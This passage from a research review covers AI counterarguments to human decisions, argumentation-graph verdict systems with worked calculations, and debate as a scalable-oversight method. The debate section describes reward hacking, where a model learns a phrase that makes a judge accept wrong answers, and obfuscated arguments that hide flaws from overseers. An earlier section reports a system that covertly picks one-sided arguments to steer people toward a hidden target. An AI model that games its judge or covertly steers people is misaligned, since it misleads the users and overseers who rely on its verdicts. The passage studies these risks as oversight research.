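Interviews suggest why. Juniors watched the group dismiss their own ideas, and seniors admitted giving less weight to a machine. One said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it". About 80% of the final decisions matched what the seniors preferred. Only 24 juniors took part. The scores with the AI's own counterarguments match those in the earlier paper exactly, so the second paper probably includes the same 12 groups. The decisions also had no right answer, so neither paper can show whether dissent made the groups more accurate.

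### Counterarguments that depend on trust

Chiang and colleagues' static and interactive advocates always opposed their target. The system in *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) instead argues for or against the AI's answer depending on how much the person trusts the AI at that moment.

For each of 30 problems, participants chose an answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and made a final choice. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. If the rating was below 5, the AI added an explanation supporting its answer to the next problem. If the rating was above 8, it added a counter-explanation. For ratings from 5 to 8, it gave only its answer and confidence. Members of the public answered school science questions with two options, and doctors chose among four diagnoses for artificial patient cases. In most of the experiments, the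 researchers simulated an AI that was 71% accurate or, in an overconfident version, 64% accurate.

Doctors accepted the AI's diagnoses more often when they trusted it more. The researchers looked only at cases in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's. When their trust was high, doctors accepted 26% of wrong AI diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

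Supporting explanations made people reject fewer right answers when their trust was low, and counter-explanations made them accept fewer wrong ones when it was high. Accuracy when trust was high rose by 8% to 20%, depending on the task. Overall accuracy was best when the same session used both, with supporting explanations shown at low trust and counter-explanations at high trust.

With counter-explanations, overreliance at high trust fell by 10% to 23%, while the sum of overreliance and underreliance fell by 19% to 36%. In at least one of the three settings, people must therefore also have rejected fewer right answers, so the counter-explanations did more than make people suspicious. The wording may explain this, because each text presented both sides while leaning towards doubt. GPT-4o was told not to dismiss the AI's answer completely, and a typical text gave a reason to believe the diagnosis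 before adding that something else was possible.

The researchers also tested the scheme with a real language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, on the science questions. The model answered each question ten times, with reasoning, and the most common answer became its advice. As the counter-explanation, the system showed the reasoning from one of the attempts that reached the other answer. If all ten attempts agreed, it had no counter-explanation to show.

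| Cases in which person and AI first disagreed | No explanation | Explanation chosen by trust |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer correct, at low or high trust | 58.4% | 67.8% |
| Right advice rejected, at low trust | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted, at high trust | 56.4% | 42.4% |

Across both levels of trust, overreliance and underreliance added up to 83.5% without explanations and 68.2% with them. Subtracting each sum from 100% gives the difference between how often people switched to right advice and how often they switched to wrong advice. That difference rose from 16.5 to 31.8 percentage points, so people seem to have become better at telling right advice from wrong.

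There are reasons for caution. Each condition had only 30 people, or 20 in the experiments with doctors. The explanations also affect later trust, so the people who reach high trust in one group may differ from those who reach it in another. Part of the benefit may come from slowing people down, because making people with high trust wait ten seconds on the science questions, with nothing extra to read, also reduced overreliance.

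Showing counter-explanations on every problem worked less well. With the overconfident AI, people whose trust was high did worse when they always saw counter-explanations than when they saw none. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people look less closely at a warning that is always there.

The scheme faces two practical problems outside a laboratory. People rarely learn straight away whether an answer was right, so they have less evidence on which to base their trust, and few would rate their trust after every question. The researchers tried to estimate trust from the history of right and wrong answers instead, but the best of five methods correlated only about 0.5 with people's own ratings, and none reliably identified moments of high or low trust.

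### Counterarguments chosen to reach a target answer

In *From Text to Trust*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) designed a system that predicts how each argument would affect a person's decision. Participants judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year or whether a defendant would reoffend. They saw a prediction from a conventional AI model, which was right 76% of the time on incomes and 62% on reoffending. GPT-4 wrote a short analysis of how each characteristic, such as age or education, might have affected the prediction.

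In a first experiment with 284 people, showing the analyses did not significantly change accuracy, overreliance or underreliance, whether people saw them all together or one at a time in random order. The researchers then used the data from the random order to train a model of how people respond.

For each case, the system works as follows. It predicts what the person would have answered alone and combines that guess with the AI's prediction, using a statistical method that tends to be more accurate than either. The result is the target answer. It then estimates how likely the person is to choose the target at present, and how each available analysis would change that likelihood. The value of an analysis is

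value = log [ P(target after the analysis) / P(target before it) ]

If an analysis would raise the chance from 40% to 50%, its value is log(0.5/0.4), or about +0.22. If it would lower the chance to 35%, its value is about −0.13. The system also accounts for effects on later analyses, because an analysis of little use now may make a later one more effective. It shows the analysis with the best total value, asks whether the person agrees with it, updates its estimate and chooses again. It stops when no remaining analysis is likely to help.

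In a second experiment, with 844 people across both tasks, participants who used this system had the highest average accuracy. On incomes, they did significantly better than people who saw only the AI's prediction. On reoffending, they did significantly better than people who saw the analyses in other ways, but Li and colleagues report no significant advantage over the AI's prediction alone. On both tasks, overreliance was significantly lower than with every other display. Underreliance did not change significantly, so there is no sign that the system made people reject more correct predictions.

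The system showed people two or three analyses per case, while those who received analyses in random order saw nearly five. Showing fewer analyses did not alone explain the benefit, because when a further experiment equalised the number shown, the system's choices still led to higher accuracy than choices made at random or by the importance of each characteristic.

The analyses the system selected were often nearly one-sided. On incomes, 64% of them supported the AI's prediction when the target matched it, compared with 11% when the target differed. To persuade someone that a person earned over $50,000, for instance, the system favored analyses about being male, working in the private sector and having a professional job. To persuade them otherwise, it favored ones about being young, being divorced or having little education.

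The selection can fail if the target is wrong. When the AI made a mistake in predicting reoffending, 37% of the analyses shown still supported its prediction. Participants never saw the target, so they could not question it or know that the system had picked the arguments to lead them towards it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use the same method to push judges towards harsher decisions about a particular group. They recommend protecting the data about people's behavior and monitoring decisions for unusual patterns.

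### Literature for and against a clinical suggestion

In medicine, the opposing text can come from published research. According to Reicherts and colleagues, Yang and colleagues used a language model to find biomedical papers for and against an AI's clinical suggestion. Cabitza and colleagues designed a display that shows radiologists evidence for and against the AI's advice. In a study by Yildirim and colleagues, radiologists preferred AI that collected evidence to AI that interpreted it for them.

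A doctor can look up a cited paper and check whether the system has described it accurately. An argument that a model has composed from memory is harder to check, and Srinivasan and Thomason warn that such explanations often contain invented details. A real paper may still mislead, because it reports what happened to a group of patients and the doctor has to decide whether their own patient resembles that group. The number of papers on each side also depends partly on which treatments researchers have chosen to study.

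### Who decides when to object

Any of these systems can lead a person to reject a right answer. This can happen when a critic invents a fault, but also when every statement in a counterargument is true, because even a correct diagnosis usually has a symptom that doesn't fit.

A rule based on trust doesn't prevent this, because high trust may be justified. If the AI is right 95% of the time and a person rates their trust at 9, then 19 of every 20 counter-explanations they see will argue against a right answer. Srinivasan and Thomason accept this point and suggest comparing trust with the AI's actual accuracy. Li and colleagues' system comes closer to this by estimating which answer is right, but it needs earlier data on how people decide the same kind of case. A hospital might collect such data for a common diagnosis, but nobody has it for the unpredictable questions people ask a chatbot.

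Leaving the choice to the person has problems too. In Kornowicz's income experiment, more than a third of the people who had to request evidence skipped it at least once, and someone who trusts the AI too much has the least reason to ask for an objection. If the developer decides, its interests may affect where it sets the threshold. Srinivasan and Thomason give the example of a company that sells an AI assistant to doctors and fears liability for the AI's errors that doctors accept. Such a company might set the system to object often, even if doctors then reject more correct diagnoses. A company that competes on speed and convenience has an incentive to make the system object less often.

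Srinivasan and Thomason recommend telling people that the system is modelling their trust. Disclosure does little harm to their own scheme, since a counter-explanation reflects the person's last trust rating and reveals nothing about the answer. Disclosure would change Li and colleagues' system more, because someone who knew that it selects arguments to support a target could often infer the target from the first argument. They would then have a recommendation to accept or reject, like the one the AI gave at the start.

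## Computing the case for and against with argumentation frameworks

When people read a critique, they have to judge for themselves how much an objection matters. In an argumentation framework, the graph of arguments described in the first section, a fixed rule determines this. Someone who disagrees with the verdict can find the argument that led to it, change it and recalculate.

### Which arguments can stand together

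The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published the basic theory in 1995. His frameworks contain only a set of arguments and a record of which ones attack which. Once someone has recorded the attacks, the theory makes no further use of what the arguments say.

In Dung's theory, a set of arguments can stand together if it meets two conditions. No member attacks another member, and whenever an outside argument attacks a member, some member of the set attacks that argument in return. Petrović, Teovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Human Compliance with Normative Principles in Argumentation*, use this example:

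- *a*: It's not going to rain today.
- *b*: It will rain, because there are clouds.
- *c*: Those are cumulus clouds, which don't produce rain.

Here *c* attacks *b*, and *b* attacks *a*. We can accept *a* only together with *c*, because only *c* attacks *b*. Nothing attacks *c*, so we reject *b*.

The most cautious of Dung's rules finds this result step by step. It first accepts every unattacked argument, here *c*. It then adds every argument that the accepted ones defend, here *a*, and repeats this step until it adds nothing new. The accepted arguments are called the grounded extension.

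This rule can't choose between two arguments that simply contradict each other, such as the supporting and refuting texts in the fact-checking experiments. Each attacks the other, so the rule has no unattacked argument to start from and accepts neither. A more permissive rule allows accepting either text, but not both. To choose between them, the framework needs another argument or some measure of the arguments' strength.

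*Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) breaks such ties with credibility scores. One example asks whether a very spicy pepper burned a hole through a man's esophagus. A news headline described a burn, but according to the body of the same report, vomiting had torn the esophagus. A scoring model rated the body text more credible than the headline (0.62 versus 0.40), so only the body text's attack counted and the headline was rejected. A language model answered "yes" from the passages alone, but correctly answered "no" when it also had the scores and the list of accepted passages.

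Using this method whenever the rule rejected a passage raised accuracy by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points across three fact-checking datasets. The gains were small partly because the method was rarely needed. With ten passages per question, the rule accepted all of them in 73% to 94% of cases.

### Adding support and strength

Quantitative bipolar frameworks extend Dung's theory by letting one argument support another as well as attack it. They also give each argument a base score from 0 to 1, which is its strength before anyone considers the other arguments. A rule then calculates each argument's final strength.

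A common rule is DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate". Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, give its full definition. It first combines all the attackers of an argument into one number, and all its supporters into another. For arguments with strengths *v*₁ to *v*ₙ, the combined strength is

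1 − (1 − *v*₁)(1 − *v*₂)…(1 − *v*ₙ)

or 0 if there are none. Call the result *S* for the supporters and *A* for the attackers. An argument with base score *b* then has a final strength of

- *b* + (1 − *b*)(*S* − *A*) if support is stronger,
- *b* − *b*(*A* − *S*) if attack is stronger,
- *b* if they are equal.

Freedman and colleagues mention the claim that drinking milk is a good idea when you have a cough. One argument for it is that milk is a traditional remedy, and one against is that no scientific studies confirm it. Suppose the claim starts at a neutral strength of 0.5, the supporting argument has strength 0.8 and the opposing argument has strength 0.6. The supporting argument is stronger by 0.2, so the claim's final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. With a cut-off of 0.5, the verdict is "true".

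Now someone objects that many traditional remedies don't work, and this objection has strength 0.5. It attacks the supporting argument, whose strength falls to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Attack is now stronger than support by 0.2, so the claim's strength falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4 and the verdict changes to "false".

A final strength of 0.6 does not mean that the claim has a 60% chance of being true. The weight of evidence, which some of the displays for evaluative AI use, does have an exact relation to probability. Under this rule, several weak arguments can also count for more than one strong argument. Five supporting arguments of strength 0.3 combine to 0.83, slightly more than a single argument of strength 0.8. If all five restate the same point, the rule counts that point five times.

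### What a user can contest

A user who thinks the verdict on milk is wrong can change any score or add an argument. The table starts from the final version of the example, where the claim has a strength of 0.4.

| Change | New strength of the claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the objection from 0.5 to 0.2 | 0.52 | True |
| Answer the objection with a new argument of strength 0.7 | 0.54 | True |
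| Lower the argument about missing studies from 0.6 to 0.3 | 0.55 | True |
| Add a second supporting argument of strength 0.5 | 0.55 | True |
| Raise the "traditional remedy" argument from 0.8 to 1 | 0.45 | False |

The last row shows that insisting on the original argument doesn't help while the objection stands. To restore the verdict by changing only the objection's score, the user has to lower it below 0.25. *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (2026) studies how to find such changes automatically. A system could then tell the user which scores would have to change to alter the outcome.

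Freedman and colleagues prove that under DF-QuAD a correction never moves the claim in the wrong direction. Adding or strengthening an argument that favors the claim can't lower the claim's strength, and adding or strengthening one that counts against it can't raise it. Arguing with a chatbot carries no such guarantee, because its next answer may change for reasons unrelated to what the user said.

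A correction may still have no effect. If one argument against the claim has strength 1, the combined attack is 1 whatever the other attackers' scores, so a user could discredit all the others without changing the result. The guarantee also covers only which way a correction moves the verdict, not whether the correction is right. Someone who lowers the score of a sound objection because they dislike it moves the verdict just as easily as someone who has found a real mistake.

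In one of the paper's examples, a language model wrongly labelled a claim false. A user who noticed a fallacy in the argument against the claim could lower that argument's score from 0.9 to 0.5, which changed the label to true. *ArgLLM-App* (2026) describes an interactive version of the system, in which users can add their own arguments. Its example graph has seven arguments about whether Ukraine will join the European Union before 2030, drawn from a document supplied to the system.

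In both cases a correction affects one claim. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) builds a tree of arguments for each option in a decision. According to Han and colleagues, it extracts reusable graphs from policy documents, so a correction could carry over to later decisions. This would increase both the benefit of a good correction and the harm of a bad one.

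The effect of a correction also depends on the rule. Under another common rule, the quadratic energy model, an argument's energy *E* is the sum of its supporters' strengths minus the sum of its attackers'. The rule uses *E*²/(1 + *E*²) in place of the difference between *S* and *A*, so small differences have little effect. In the milk example, the claim's strength is 0.519 before the objection. The objection lowers the supporting argument's strength only from 0.8 to 0.64, which leaves the claim at 0.501, so the verdict is still "true". The objection would need a strength of about 0.58 to flip the verdict, compared with 0.25 under DF-QuAD. Dung's original rules, which have no supporters or scores, would reject the claim even before the objection, because nothing answers the point about missing studies.

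The arguments about milk give no reason to choose one rule over another. A user who contests a score can see its effect, but few could judge whether the rule is reasonable.

### Language models that argue and then calculate

Drawing such graphs by hand takes a lot of work. Freedman and colleagues have a language model do it, and call the resulting system an argumentative language model. The model receives a claim and writes one argument for it and one against. In a two-layer version, it also writes an argument for and against each of those two, which makes seven arguments including the claim. The same model scores the strength of each argument. DF-QuAD then calculates the claim's final strength, and the system labels the claim true if the result is above 0.5.

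The claim needs a base score too. The researchers tried a neutral 0.5 and, alternatively, the model's own estimate of how likely the claim is to be true.

They tested seven models on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. The sets covered common misconceptions, multi-step reasoning questions, and medical exam questions. They also tested a larger model, GPT-4o, on the medical claims. The averages below are calculated from their results for all 22 combinations of model and dataset.

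| Method | Average accuracy | GPT-4o, medical claims |
|---|---|---|
| Ask whether the claim is true | 67% | 85% |
| Ask how confident the model is | 66% | 82% |
| Ask for step-by-step reasoning first | 69% | 85% |
| One layer of arguments, neutral start | 61% | 74% |
| Two layers, neutral start | 62% | 76% |
| One layer, starting from the model's estimate | 67% | 83% |
| Two layers, starting from the model's estimate | 66% | 80% |

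Freedman and colleagues conclude that their method performs about as well as step-by-step prompting, with the advantage that people can inspect and contest it. This conclusion is fair for the versions that start from the model's own estimate. But asking the model for that estimate alone gives almost the same accuracy, so the arguments improve accuracy very little.

In the version with one layer and a neutral start, the result depends only on the arguments. With one argument on each side, the claim ends above 0.5 exactly when the supporting argument has the higher score. The system is then like the reader in the second section who picks the more convincing of two texts. GPT-4o picked the right side of its own pairs 74% of the time on medical claims, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.9 between the true side and the false side. It was right 85% of the time when asked directly, so the two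 arguments and their scores lost some of the information behind its direct answers.

The choice of rule affected accuracy less than the milk example might suggest. The extended version of *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (2024) compares DF-QuAD with the quadratic energy model. With one layer and a neutral start, accuracy was identical for every model and dataset, as expected if both rules only compare two scores. In the other setups, accuracy differed by at most five points. The two rules may still give different verdicts on individual claims that score near 0.5.

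### Newer methods and a less favorable test

Much of the later work is on improving the arguments or their scores. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (Zhou, Dejl and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of obtaining the scores and found that asking the model for them directly worked better than considerably more complex methods. *MArgE* (2025) combines arguments from several models, which should help when the models make different mistakes but not when they all make the same ones.

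*Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) trains models to write and score arguments, and rewards them based on the calculated result. It keeps the claim's starting score at 0.5, so the verdict depends only on the arguments. It adds a third verdict, "uncertain", which seems appropriate for claims like the one about milk, where a single modest objection can flip the answer.

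Han and colleagues ran the most demanding comparison, using a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They gave it transcripts of online debates, formal debates, court cases and Wikipedia discussions, and asked it to predict outcomes such as which side won. On 2,186 predictions, the model was right 74.4% of the time when asked directly. Freedman and colleagues' system was right 65.7% of the time with one layer and 64.6% with two. The system used a neutral starting score of 0.5, which had also lowered accuracy in its original tests, and it was built to check claims, not to predict who wins an argument.

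Han and colleagues' own method did better. It generates arguments from the point of view of each speaker, scores each argument separately from its link to the next one, and takes the claim's starting score from a second model. Its accuracy was 78.4%, compared with 77.0% for the second model alone. With a neutral starting score, accuracy fell to about 75%.

One formal debate was about whether to accept performance-enhancing drugs in sport. The second model initially scored the claim that the side in favor would win over more of the audience at 0.385. The arguments raised the score to 0.526, which gave the right verdict. Two of the arguments questioned whether emotional anecdotes would persuade undecided voters. Without the links from those two, the score would have been 0.492 and the verdict wrong.

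The graph was less useful when the second model was already confident. Among predictions it made with at least 80% confidence, the arguments corrected 25 errors and introduced 33. Paired texts show a similar pattern with people.

Calculating the verdict with the rule was right 78.4% of the time, which was more accurate than asking a model to read the arguments and decide. DeepSeek was right 73.9% of the time when it was given the same arguments as text, and 75.1% when it was also given the graph and all the scores.

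Adding a graph does not always help. On a set of real-world claims with ten retrieved passages each, an earlier graph method called ArgRAG was right 62.3% of the time, compared with 78.0% for a model that simply read the passages.

### Graphs that produce a verdict and graphs that justify one

In the system built by Freedman and colleagues, the graph produces the verdict, so changing the graph may change the verdict. They therefore call the explanation faithful, meaning it shows how the system actually reached its answer. Yin and colleagues make the same point about their proposal to rank several hypotheses with argument graphs.

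A model can also answer first and draw a graph of arguments afterwards. Such a graph is still a one-sided explanation, even if it includes objections, because the model had already chosen its answer. Changing an argument in the graph does not change that answer.

Researchers can also build a graph to study how a model reaches an answer. *Latent Debate* (2025) treats a model's processing of the last few words of a prompt as a series of arguments for and against a statement, then calculates a verdict from them. This graph stands in for the model's own processing. It can help researchers if it predicts the model's answers well, but a user who edited it would not change how the model reaches those answers.

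Even when the graph produces the verdict, it can leave part of that verdict unexplained. In one illustration by Freedman and colleagues, the supporting argument scores 0.85, the attacking argument scores 0.70 and the claim ends at 0.75. Working backwards through DF-QuAD shows that the language model must have given the claim about 0.7 before considering either argument. The graph explains the rise from 0.7 to 0.75, but the model gave no explanation for the initial 0.7, which was already high enough for a verdict of "true". Starting from a neutral score avoids this problem but reduces accuracy.

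The arguments' scores are just as opaque. A model that treats the false claim about Joe Torre's rank as true would probably score the argument for it higher, and the rule would then use that mistaken score to compute the verdict. The user can correct the score, but only after looking up the rank.

### How people read argument graphs

People can use a graph to contest an answer only if they understand the graph roughly as its designers intended. Petrović and colleagues tested whether people do, using the three arguments about rain and three similar ones about natural and lab-produced water. They asked 1,048 people in the UK and the US to rate the strength of each argument from 1 to 5. In Dung's theory, *c* defends *a* from *b*, so people should rate *a* above *b*, and *c* at least as high as *a*.

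Only 10% to 17% of people in each group gave ratings that fit this pattern. For the rain arguments without a graph, the average ratings were 2.3 for *a*, 3.2 for *b* and 4.1 for *c*. Participants seem to have accepted that *c* was the strongest argument, but not that it made *a* acceptable again. Showing them a graph of the attacks made no significant difference.

The ratings don't necessarily show poor reasoning. The argument that it won't rain is a bare statement, while the other two give reasons, and Dung's framework ignores that difference. A framework with base scores could reproduce the ratings by giving *a* a low base score. *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation* (2017) also argues for frameworks with support links and probabilities. The method may have affected the ratings too. Petrović and colleagues note that Rahwan and colleagues had earlier found different results when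 they introduced the arguments one at a time and tracked the average rating of *a*.

Training seems to help. *Graphical Representation Enhances Human Compliance with Principles for Graded Argumentation Semantics* (Vesic, Yun and Teovanovic, 2022) reports a study in which 98 students in Belgrade took a short tutorial on arguments and attacks, then completed 16 tasks. Students who saw graphs as well as text followed the theory's principles more often than students who saw only text on all 44 measures, and the difference was statistically significant on 27. For example, they followed the principle that an unattacked argument should be stronger than an attacked one 73% of the time, compared with 47% for students who saw only text. Even after the tutorial, about a quarter of participants picked the wrong graph when asked which of three matched a text.

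Neither experiment measured whether people reached true conclusions. Someone can follow every principle and still be wrong if the arguments are false. *Approximating Human Models During Argumentation-based Dialogues* (2024) describes a study in which 150 people exchanged arguments with an AI assistant, but the study's hypotheses were about their trust and how well the system could estimate their knowledge. Freedman and colleagues left testing their system with people to future work.

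### The effect of a graph on catching errors

*Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured whether people accepted wrong answers. GPT-5.4 received a puzzle and an answer, which might be right or wrong, and justified that answer with a graph of reasons and objections. The researchers then turned each graph into ordinary text with headings and bullet points, keeping the content the same.

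The experiment had 204 participants. About half solved logic puzzles in words, and the others solved visual pattern puzzles. Each person answered 15 questions, saw the graph or the text for each one, and could then revise their answer. Five of the 15 explanations argued for a wrong answer.

On the logic puzzles, people with graphs accepted wrong answers 14 percentage points less often than people with text, and corrected them 13 points more often. These differences were only just statistically significant, but they were larger and clearer on hard puzzles, at 20 and 18 points. Across all hard puzzles, people with graphs rightly accepted or rejected the explanation's answer more often, but by less than six points, which could be chance.

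On the visual puzzles, graphs made people worse at checking answers. They rejected right answers 19 points more often and corrected wrong ones 23 points less often. Wang and colleagues suggest this happened because readers had to keep the picture in mind while reading abstract statements about it. Participants asked for highlighting on the picture itself, which had helped in the maze experiment.

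The logic puzzles suited graphs because they contained everything needed to solve them and because the reasoning behind wrong answers had visible faults. In a separate set of 60 graphs for wrong answers, the researchers found that half contained a wrong conclusion drawn from valid evidence and 43% contained false evidence. Graphs for right answers had almost none of these faults.

People again preferred the format that helped them less. They found graphs more demanding and less satisfying than text on logic puzzles, but more engaging and helpful on visual puzzles. One participant who noticed a mistake in a logic graph wrote, "Once I encountered that I didn't trust the AI". With graphs, people who enjoy effortful thinking had a larger drop in accepting wrong answers, but also a larger rise in rejecting right ones.

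This is the only one of these user studies that measured reliance on an AI's answer, and its participants could not change the graph. None of the studies let people contest a calculated verdict and then checked whether doing so made them right more often. So although corrections are formally guaranteed to move the verdict in the intended direction, these studies provide no evidence that users make good corrections.

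### Graphs too large to read

A graph with one supporter and one attacker for each argument has seven arguments after two layers, 15 after three and 31 after four. In Han and colleagues' method, the graph also grows with the number of speakers. A debate between eight people produces 25 arguments with two layers and 41 with three.

Before their experiment, Wang and colleagues showed an early version of their graphs to ten people who used language models daily. One asked, "how did it generate so many nodes?" Another suggested a limit of three or four layers, with three to five arguments in each. The final design shortened each argument to a few words and let people open or close parts of the graph. Even so, about 18% of the people who used graphs for logic puzzles complained about the branching.

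A smaller graph can be as accurate as a larger one. In the tests by Freedman and colleagues, adding a second layer to the version that starts from the model's estimate lowered average accuracy from 67% to 66%. In the tests by Han and colleagues, adding a second layer raised the accuracy of their method by only 0.1 points. A designer could therefore show one layer by default. But the second layer contains the replies to each argument, and a reader who sees only the argument that milk is a traditional remedy might not think to ask whether such remedies work.

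For large graphs, Freedman and colleagues instead suggest calculating which arguments influence the verdict most and having people check only those. This would save time when an argument's score is too high, because that argument would probably be among those shown. But an important objection whose score is too low would have little influence on the verdict, so the reader might never see it.

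## From two statements to a debate: the oversight proposal

Debate is another way to handle an argument too large to read. Two AI systems choose which branch of the argument to pursue, and the judge reads only that branch. Each side can answer the other, and may correct a false statement before the judge decides. Each side also has an incentive to win, unlike ChatGPT when it wrote both texts in the fact-checking experiments. Developers can train the systems on the judge's verdicts, so that they learn over many rounds which arguments win.

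*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the proposal. It addresses a problem now called scalable oversight, which is how to reward a model for the right behavior when people can't easily judge that behavior. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives the example of a model that writes code for people who can't tell from reading it whether it will run.

### The game

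Two systems, Alice and Bob, see a question and each gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss. Alice and Bob can be copies of the same model, which keeps them equally strong.

Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate should end when neither side has a reply that would change the judge's mind. That may be well after the judge first feels sure.

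The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, the best strategy for both sides is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Both may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the claim is true in a given setting.

The first experiment in "AI safety via debate" used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that recognised a digit from six pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, it was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest player each named a digit and took turns revealing pixels, the judge sided with the honest player on 88.9% of the images. However, the players could not fake pixels, so the experiment did not test debates in which a language model can invent facts.

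### Narrowing a dispute to one checkable point

A debate can settle a large question by repeatedly halving the part in dispute. One example in the 2018 paper is counting prime numbers. In a small version, Alice claims there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). At each step, Alice has to split the disputed range in half and give a count for each half, and Bob picks which half to dispute.

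| Alice's claim | Alice's split | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 primes from 1 to 16 | 4 from 1 to 8, 3 from 9 to 16 | 9 to 16 |
| 3 primes from 9 to 16 | 2 from 9 to 12, 1 from 13 to 16 | 9 to 12 |
| 2 primes from 9 to 12 | 1 from 9 to 10, 1 from 11 to 12 | 9 to 10 |
| 1 prime from 9 to 10 | 9 is prime, 10 is not | 9 |

The judge now has to check only the number 9, which is 3 × 3, so Alice loses. Alice could have hidden the extra prime elsewhere, but if a total is too high, the count for at least one of its halves must be too high. If Alice had said six and counted honestly, Bob would have had no false count to dispute. For a billion numbers, the debate takes about 30 halvings, and the judge still checks only one number and some additions.

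Irving and colleagues generalise this with a result from complexity theory, the study of how much computing problems require. They replace the human judge with a program that can make only quick checks. If a single system gives this judge an answer and supporting evidence, the judge can settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, like a sudoku. In a two-turn debate, Alice wins if she can make some statement that leaves the judge on her side after every possible reply. Each further turn adds another "some" or "every" to this condition. With enough turns, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns.

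The theorem assumes that both sides play perfectly and that the judge never gets the final check wrong. At every split, Bob has to know which half is false, however hard that is to work out. The researchers describe the result as an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

### Advice for a person and reward for training

A debate can help a person decide what to believe, or it can supply the reward for training a model. The 2018 proposal uses debate for training. Once trained, the model can answer questions without a debate.

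These uses require different things from the judge. Suppose that, after reading debates, a judge accepts 30% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Someone who followed the judge's verdicts would reject most of the right answers. Yet the same verdicts could work as a training reward, because right answers would receive three times as much reward on average as wrong ones, and training favors answers that receive more reward.

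Debate can also help readers but fail as a training method. Suppose a judge is right 95% of the time but accepts any answer that contains a certain phrase. If no current model uses the phrase, the debates will help readers. But a model trained on the judge's verdicts may happen to produce it, receive full reward for wrong answers and learn to use it every time, which researchers call reward hacking. Researchers therefore have to test separately whether debates help readers and how well debate works as a training method.

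Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested debate as a source of training rewards but did not train a model with them. A stronger model proposed solutions to programming and logic problems, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged. Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models. In those pairings, the judge accepted wrong solutions 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. This pattern is useful for training because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model that its flaw is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

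In the other two pairings, the critic was about as good as the judge at telling right solutions from wrong, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's claims without checking them. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and replies made no measurable difference. Replies may matter more in training, where the systems have time to learn misleading arguments that need an answer.

### Flaws that neither side can find

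Bob wins the dispute about primes because he can count the primes in each half. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* described the obfuscated arguments problem, which can arise when a debater can't trace an error. In this case, Alice gives a long argument for a false conclusion. Bob may know that the conclusion is false, but neither of them can tell which step is wrong.

A long argument with a flaw can be easier to make than to refute. Suppose the argument has 100 steps, one of them false. If Bob has to challenge one step and can only guess which is false, he will pick a sound one 99% of the time and Alice will win. The judge can't solve this by distrusting any long argument that survives a challenge, because a sound argument of 100 steps would look the same.

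One reply is to limit how much computing the honest side needs. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes debates in which the side with the right answer has the higher expected reward, even if it can do only a feasible amount of computing and its opponent can do vastly more. But the task must be a step-by-step procedure that the honest side can carry out, consulting human judgment where necessary. The guarantee does not cover a model that recognises the right answer but cannot spell out such a procedure.

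*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) instead changes Bob's role. Alice breaks a claim into smaller ones, and Bob gives a probability for each without having to choose one to attack. Alice then picks the claim whose probability seems most wrong, and they repeat the process on it until they reach a claim the judge can check.

In the 100-step example, Bob could rate every step 99% likely. If errors are independent, the chance that all 100 steps are true is only 37%, so Bob has cast doubt on the conclusion without finding the flaw. Alice can gain only by showing that one of the ratings is wrong, and she doesn't know where the flaw is either.

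The drawback of this protection is that a true claim may fail if its only support is a long chain of steps. The guarantee for true claims requires stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims must not greatly change the verdict on the main one. A chain of 100 necessary steps is not stable, since lowering the probability of each from 100% to 99% makes a certain conclusion unlikely. The honest side therefore needs an argument that holds up under small changes, such as one with several independent lines of evidence.

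The theory also assumes that Bob learns the best response to Alice's strategy. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small models with one to eight billion parameters to play this game on reading-comprehension questions. Bob's probabilities did not become reliably more accurate, and Alice's smaller claims often had little to do with the main one. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and how models learn, and don't consider the theory refuted. Their models learned too little for the experiment to test whether obfuscation gives an advantage.

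### Judges with predictable mistakes

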